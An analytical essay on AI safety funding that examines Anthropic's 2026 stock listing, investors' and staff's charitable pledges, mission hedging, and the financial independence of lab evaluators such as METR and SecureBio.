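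Funders can stay involved with a lab without endorsing everything it does if they say openly what they do not support. A commenter asked Benjamin Ross Hoffman whether safety researchers could influence OpenAI from inside. He replied that they had a chance only if everyone knew that no credible person thought the lab's original plan was good for long-term safety. That condition is extreme, and few labs would want a director who publicly rejected their plan. Tallinn took a milder course in 2023, when he publicly questioned whether the labs he had funded should be building such systems at all.

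### How to tell influence from endorsement

Outsiders rarely see what a connector says in private, but they can look for three things:

- The lab has made a costly change that it had previously resisted.
- The connector can criticise the lab in public and keep his position.
- The lab would lose something if he withdrew.

The best evidence that a safety funder has influenced a lab is a change that requires the lab to give up something valuable, as long as outsiders wait to see whether the lab carries it out. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new alignment team, and one forum commenter thought this showed that Open Philanthropy's grant had been worthwhile. Another replied that the lab's computing power would soon dwarf what it had in 2023. If it grew 4.2-fold a year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 total (0.2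 / 4.2⁴). OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. Looking for such changes can also miss real influence, because a connector may talk a lab out of a bad plan before outsiders hear of it.

Public criticism is easier to observe, but a director's legal duties may keep him from voicing it. An investor without a board seat, like Tallinn at Anthropic, should find this test easier to pass. The hardest test to judge in advance is whether losing a connector would hurt the lab. It helps to ask what he provides that the lab could not easily get elsewhere, and whether he has ever said what would make him leave.

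Open Philanthropy's partnership with OpenAI does badly on these tests. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary even though Karnofsky was reportedly unhappy about it, and outsiders learned of his displeasure only because Musk sued. When someone asked Karnofsky in 2022 whether OpenAI made people sign agreements not to criticise it, he said he did not know and had not signed one. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign them. Toner criticised the lab in public while she was a director, and Sutskever told Altman that he supported removing her.

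It is less clear whether OpenAI would have lost anything if Open Philanthropy had withdrawn. Karnofsky's departure in 2021 did not test this, because he left over a conflict of interest and without public protest. If Hoffman was right that OpenAI wanted the endorsement, Open Philanthropy could have bargained by threatening to withdraw it. If Altman would not have minded a refusal, as Moskovitz remembers, the endorsement probably did less harm, but it also gave Karnofsky little to bargain with.

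## What changes when safety funders profit from the labs?

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made its early safety-minded investors much richer and could multiply the money available for AI safety. But most of the people who promised that money could still legally keep it, and staff can't sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. The donors' wealth also depends on Anthropic, which makes it harder for nonprofits that assess the company to stay independent of it.

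### What the early investors gained

Anthropic sold more than 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest listing in history, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*. Sloan's *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* gives a total of $107.3 billion, which includes shares the company sold privately at the same time. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and trading opened at $111.50.

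Forbes estimated that Tallinn owned 1.15% of Anthropic, worth $15.6 billion at the offer price, or about 260 times the $60 million he is thought to have invested. His exact holding is not public, and estimates differ by billions of euros, according to Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026). Some of the difference may come from how people count the shares. A 1.15% stake in a $1.5 trillion company would be worth more than $17 billion, so Forbes probably left out some shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. American rules require a prospectus to name the owners of more than 5% of a company's voting shares, and Tallinn is far below that.

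Moskovitz also invested early, but Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes him as saying, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." According to KSL, a spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna told the New York Times that they had moved the stake in 2025 into a nonprofit, which the spokesperson did not name. Forbes estimated that the shares were worth $500 million that November. It later put the holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth up to $12 billion at the offer price.

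It is still unclear which nonprofit owns the shares. Good Ventures, the couple's main foundation, reported assets of $10.1 billion in its latest available tax filing, but the filing groups private companies together without naming them. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

Moskovitz's statement is believable, because American law forbids a charity from paying its profits to its founders. The transfer therefore removed his private gain. But a charity that owns Anthropic shares can give away more when the company does well, so the people who spend its money still have a reason to want the share price to rise.

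FTX's creditors missed most of the gain on the largest early investment. In 2024, the bankrupt exchange's administrators sold the stake, which had cost $500 million, for about $1.3 billion. At the offer price, it would have been worth roughly $37 billion.

### Should a donor invest first and give later?

Tallinn invested in 2021 to keep out investors who were careless about safety and to have a say in the company. His gains now support another argument for investing. Philanthropists call it mission hedging, the idea that a donor who fears rapid progress in AI should own shares in the companies making it. If progress is fast, the shares rise and can pay for safety work when it is most urgent. They do badly if progress is slow, but then there is more time to prepare. According to ERR, Tallinn hopes to give the returns from his AI investments to AI safety nonprofits.

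An example shows when the argument works. Suppose a donor has $100 million to invest, and fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. If the donor buys shares in an AI lab, they will be worth $400 million if progress is fast and nothing if it is slow. If the donor buys a diversified fund instead, it will be worth $200 million either way. Both investments have an expected value of $200 million.

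Suppose a dollar of safety work does three times as much good if progress is fast as it does if progress is slow. If one unit is the good that $1 million does in the slow case, the lab shares produce 0.5 × 400 × 3 = 600 units on average. The general fund produces 0.5 × 200 × 3 + 0.5 × 200 × 1 = 400. The expected sum is the same, but the donor does 50% more good with the lab shares because they provide more money when it is more useful.

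The money from lab shares may, however, come too late. If fast progress halves the good each dollar does, the lab shares produce 100 units and the general fund 150. When the expected returns are equal, the lab shares are the better choice only if money is more useful when progress is fast than when it is slow. A donor who thinks AI will soon do most safety research might expect money for computing power to be very useful late in AI development, while one who thinks the work needs people with ten years' experience should expect money to be much less useful by then.

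Donors also need time to find good projects. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Berger said in July 2026 that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to developments in AI. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, concluded that if a lot of money was going to reach the same charities the following year, an ordinary donor's dollar would do more good if given right away, before the best projects were fully funded.

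Tallinn's return counts strongly against this objection. If he had given the $60 million to nonprofits instead of investing it in Anthropic, each dollar would have had to do 260 times as much good as a dollar from his shares does today to match the investment. Early donations would rarely be that much more effective unless later ones turned out to be useless. But he could not have known in 2021 that the shares would rise so far, and many investments in young companies end in a total loss. He also did not have to choose between investing and donating, because he was giving to safety nonprofits throughout.

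The hedge can also increase the danger it is meant to offset. Tallinn bought new shares from Anthropic, so the company could spend his money on staff and computing power. Someone who buys existing shares on the stock market gets much the same hedge, but the money goes to the seller and helps the company only indirectly.

An investor who gains billions from the race may also come to tolerate it. Tallinn has kept speaking out so far. In September 2026, with the listing approaching, he spent a week at the United Nations General Assembly explaining the dangers, and he said in a statement that people were taking part in a race to build technology that could destroy humanity. Speaking out puts little of his money at risk, since one investor's warnings hardly move the share price. His support in 2023 for legal limits on computing power is better evidence that his stake hasn't swayed him, because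 such limits could have made Anthropic much less valuable, though his stake was also worth far less then.

Rauno Miljand, who runs the investment firm Metaplanet with Tallinn, thinks they win whether Anthropic succeeds or fails. He told the Wall Street Journal that it would be good if Anthropic failed and its value fell to zero, because that would probably mean nobody had reached superintelligence and humanity had gained some extra years. If Anthropic succeeds, they will have a fortune to spend, and he has been trying to work out how to use it for humanity's benefit.

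Miljand's argument leaves out some of the ways in which events could go:

| | Superintelligence comes soon | Superintelligence does not come soon |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic succeeds** | Tallinn has money for safety work, if there is still time to use it | He has money and time |
| **Anthropic fails** | A competitor leads, and he has lost money when it is most needed | He has less money but more time |

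If a less careful company beat Anthropic, Anthropic's shares could become worthless, and Tallinn's hedge would fail in the worst case for him. He could protect himself by owning part of every leading lab, and Metaplanet also owns a stake in Musk's AI company. But that would mean financing more of the competitors whose race he fears. Anthropic's shares would also be useless if the company succeeded but people lost control of its AI.

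### How much money is there, and who controls it?

Tallinn lists about $170 million in donations to AI safety. He estimates that the world spends less than $1 billion a year on it. The sums connected with Anthropic are much larger, but they are mostly promises, and much of the money will go to other causes.

| Money | Approximate size | Can the owner still keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's listed gifts to AI safety | $170 million over many years | No, he has already given it |
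| Tallinn's Anthropic shares | $15.6 billion | Yes |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's former shares | Up to $12 billion | No, a nonprofit owns them |
| The seven founders' pledges | $112 billion | Yes |
| Staff pledges | $23 billion | It depends on whether staff carry them out |
| Anthropic's additions to staff gifts | $53 billion | Anthropic adds its shares when staff give theirs |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Yes, the company owns the fund |

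Except for the staff pledges, the first five rows use the offer price for any Anthropic shares. The staff pledges and the last two rows are estimates at later prices. Some of the sums may overlap, so adding them up would be misleading.

All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. According to the prospectus, these pledges are voluntary and the founders can revoke them. The founders would keep control even if they fulfilled the pledges. Together they hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and they keep it as long as they own at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. After giving away 80%, they would still own 20%.

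About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee gives, and one for each that a newer employee gives, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges that staff made before 30 September 2026.

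Pledging shares to charity also gives an employee some power inside the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi explains that staff receive extra votes on certain special matters almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged. If the founders and employees vote together, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. An employee who cares about safety therefore has two reasons to pledge. But this rule gives the most influence to the people who received the most shares, and they have a good deal to lose if the company slows down.

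In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. It plans to add another two percentage points each time its value rises by another 50% of the listing price, starting at about $124.50 a share. The fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Anthropic says it might also give to charities or pay groups of people directly.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and its shares carry no votes. Unlike an American private foundation, the fund doesn't have to give away about 5% of its assets each year or publish its tax returns. On $80 billion, a 5% payout would be $4 billion a year, over four times what Tallinn thinks the world spends on AI safety. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, says in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?*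 (2026) that Anthropic could even take the money back.

Anthropic has promised to report on what the fund does and not to use its shares for lobbying or political giving. But Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, pointed out in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that transparency is voluntary. The fund is best understood as part of the company's budget that Anthropic has publicly promised to spend well.

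Current and former employees have to wait up to six months after the listing to sell their shares, and the founders have to wait up to a year to sell the rest of theirs. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the listing. Together they raised nearly $2 billion, about twice Tallinn's estimate of what the world spends on AI safety in a year. Both Amodeis had also sold shares in June 2025 and April 2026, when Anthropic arranged for employees to sell some early.

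Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that groups linked to effective altruism and AI safety research will get a lot of it, but employees are also considering global health and animal welfare. At least one founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children. If 10% of the staff pledges and the company's additions went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive about $760 million a year. That would raise current spending by more than three-quarters, even if the founders and the Public Benefit Fund gave nothing.

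### From grantmaker to employee

Karnofsky once decided which safety nonprofits received Open Philanthropy's money, and now he works for Anthropic, which some of them may review. He joined in 2025 and led work on the February 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the policy recommends that large AI companies pay for outside bodies to review their safety claims. These reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic.

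Karnofsky pointed out a difficulty with this on LessWrong. He wrote that many Anthropic employees are part of the AI safety community socially, and that they "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares can therefore still get most of its income from people who do.

He deserves credit for raising the problem, but he is badly placed to solve it. His wife, Daniela Amodei, owned shares worth about $24 billion after the listing, though she has pledged to give most of them away. When he led the largest AI safety funder, he also helped pay for much of the field that reviewers will come from. A nonprofit that hopes for money from his former colleagues at Coefficient Giving or his current ones at Anthropic may hesitate to criticise a policy he wrote.

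In the same post, Karnofsky argued for getting companies to do more to reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. Critics see this as an example of Anthropic employees believing what suits them. That may be partly true, but he already doubted the value of delay in 2017, before Anthropic existed. His job there can't be the source of this view, though it gives him a reason not to reconsider it. The influence of his relationship with Daniela Amodei is harder to rule out, because they were already engaged by 2017.

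### Can nonprofits assess their donors' company?

Donations from Anthropic's staff could influence a nonprofit by tying its income to Anthropic's share price or by making it afraid of losing donors, and the second danger is much greater. Suppose people with Anthropic shares supply $6 million of an evaluator's $10 million budget, and give in proportion to their wealth. If the evaluator publishes a critical report and the share price falls by 1%, it loses $60,000. If the report offends the donors and they leave, it loses $6 million, and its staff can understand this without any threat from the donors.

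METR, the nonprofit with the closest access to Anthropic, tries to avoid this by refusing money from the labs it assesses and from their employees. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Its donors include the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts, as well as groups connected with effective altruism. Labs do let METR use their models for free for testing. Its conflict-of-interest policy says that nobody has ever paid METR for an assessment that identifies a company.

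In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass accused METR of a financial conflict of interest in a post that drew nearly five million views. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, that both support METR, and that METR's reviews of Anthropic are suspiciously positive. Protos did not check the accusation. It is not clear that Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving owns the shares, and METR has many other donors.

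Bass also makes the less plausible claim that the same funders pay for alarming journalism about AI to increase Anthropic's value. Coefficient Giving has supplied most of the Tarbell Center's money, but Tarbell says its donors do not control its reporting. Frightening articles might make Anthropic's technology look powerful, but they might also lead to laws that cost the company a great deal.

Still, METR's list of donors shows how hard it is to find AI safety money with no connection to Anthropic, though a connection doesn't prove bias. One donor, Schmidt Sciences, is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who invested in Anthropic's first round. METR itself began as a team at the Alignment Research Center under Christiano, who was later one of Anthropic's trustees. Anthropic's other chosen evaluators include Faculty, a London company in which Tallinn owned almost 9% in 2020. Faculty now belongs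 to the consultancy Accenture, so he has probably sold his stake.

Evaluators also need the lab's permission to see anything. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. It then described giving METR access much like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic's computers, office space and access to its internal systems. This makes METR's work far better informed, but also dependent on things that only Anthropic can provide.

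The terms give METR some protection. Anthropic cannot veto its findings. It can require METR to remove narrowly defined details, but METR can object publicly without revealing them. SecureBio, Kaufman's employer, has more limited access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review of part of the August 2026 risk report is finished, which gives the small nonprofit a reason to avoid displeasing the company until then.

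Donors can also affect what people say about the labs by choosing whom not to fund. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving could have had other reasons. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it doubted MIRI's research years before Anthropic existed. But one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". If so, groups that want a pause will get less money than groups that want better testing, even if every donor thinks she is choosing the best projects.

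Wolfolds warned that nonprofits also tend to change their programmes to suit "where the money is". A researcher may propose a project that a lab would find useful instead of one that criticises the lab, because she thinks the useful one is easier to fund, and nobody will see the project she did not propose. Tallinn is a partial counterexample, since he owns Anthropic shares but has supported the Future of Life Institute, which asked Anthropic and the other labs to stop. However, he was rich before he invested, and most of his friends do not work at Anthropic.

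### What would make the money safer?

**Disclosure** is the easiest remedy. Transformer's article on Anthropic's staff disclosed that Coefficient Giving was Transformer's main funder and that Kaufman had donated to its publisher, Tarbell, so readers could decide how much to trust the account. But disclosure doesn't remove the dependence, and it is useful only if it is complete. Moskovitz and Tuna have disclosed that a nonprofit owns their former shares, but without its name, outsiders cannot check which grants those shares fund.

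**Recusal** means that someone with a conflict stays out of a decision. Tallinn refused a seat on Anthropic's board for a similar reason. A grantmaker can ask an employee whose husband works at a lab not to handle grants to that lab's critics. Recusal works well when a few people have conflicts and others can take their place, but badly in a community where the funders, reviewers and lab employees have been friends, housemates and colleagues for over ten years.

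**Selling the shares** would remove a donor's financial interest in Anthropic's share price. Tallinn had a reason to keep his when the company was small, because a buyer less worried about safety might have used the votes to demand faster growth. That reason is much weaker now that the founders control 50.1% of the votes and thousands of investors trade the rest. He has little power over the company now, and selling most of his stake would barely reduce it or change his friendships there.

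A donor who believes in mission hedging would object to selling shares, because they might be worth more later. FTX's creditors missed out on large gains because of an early sale. A sensible compromise is for donors to sell enough shares each year to fund several years of grants in advance. An evaluator with three years of funding in the bank can publish a critical report without worrying about its own survival, and the donor keeps the remaining shares as a hedge.

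**Independent grant committees** let someone other than the donor decide which nonprofits get money. Coefficient Giving has set up funds that several donors can join, and it invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. But a donor who can leave each year still has power over the committee, and members from the same small community may share the donor's blind spots. An independent committee would need members who own no shares in the labs and money that donors could not take back. Many employees may instead use donor-advised funds, which are convenient and save tax but leave the donor to choose where the money goes.

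**Diverse funding** is a nonprofit's best protection against losing a donor. Cameron Meyer Shorb, whose Wild Animal Initiative may receive some of the Anthropic money, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Many had counted on grants from Bankman-Fried when FTX collapsed. But a nonprofit with ten donors who all own Anthropic shares is not much safer than a nonprofit with one, because the donors will all become poorer if the shares fall and may dislike the same report. METR's money from Packard and Pew is valuable because those fortunes came from computers and oil, long before anyone invested in AI labs.

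An evaluator needs stricter funding rules than a research charity. A charity that studies how to interpret AI models can take money from Anthropic's staff if it discloses the donations, because other scientists can check its results. An evaluator working inside the company sees things that others cannot, so readers have to trust its account. METR is right to refuse donations from Anthropic's staff, even though this excludes it from what may soon be the largest source of money in its field. Its remaining weakness is that Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, which no change in METR's funding can fix.
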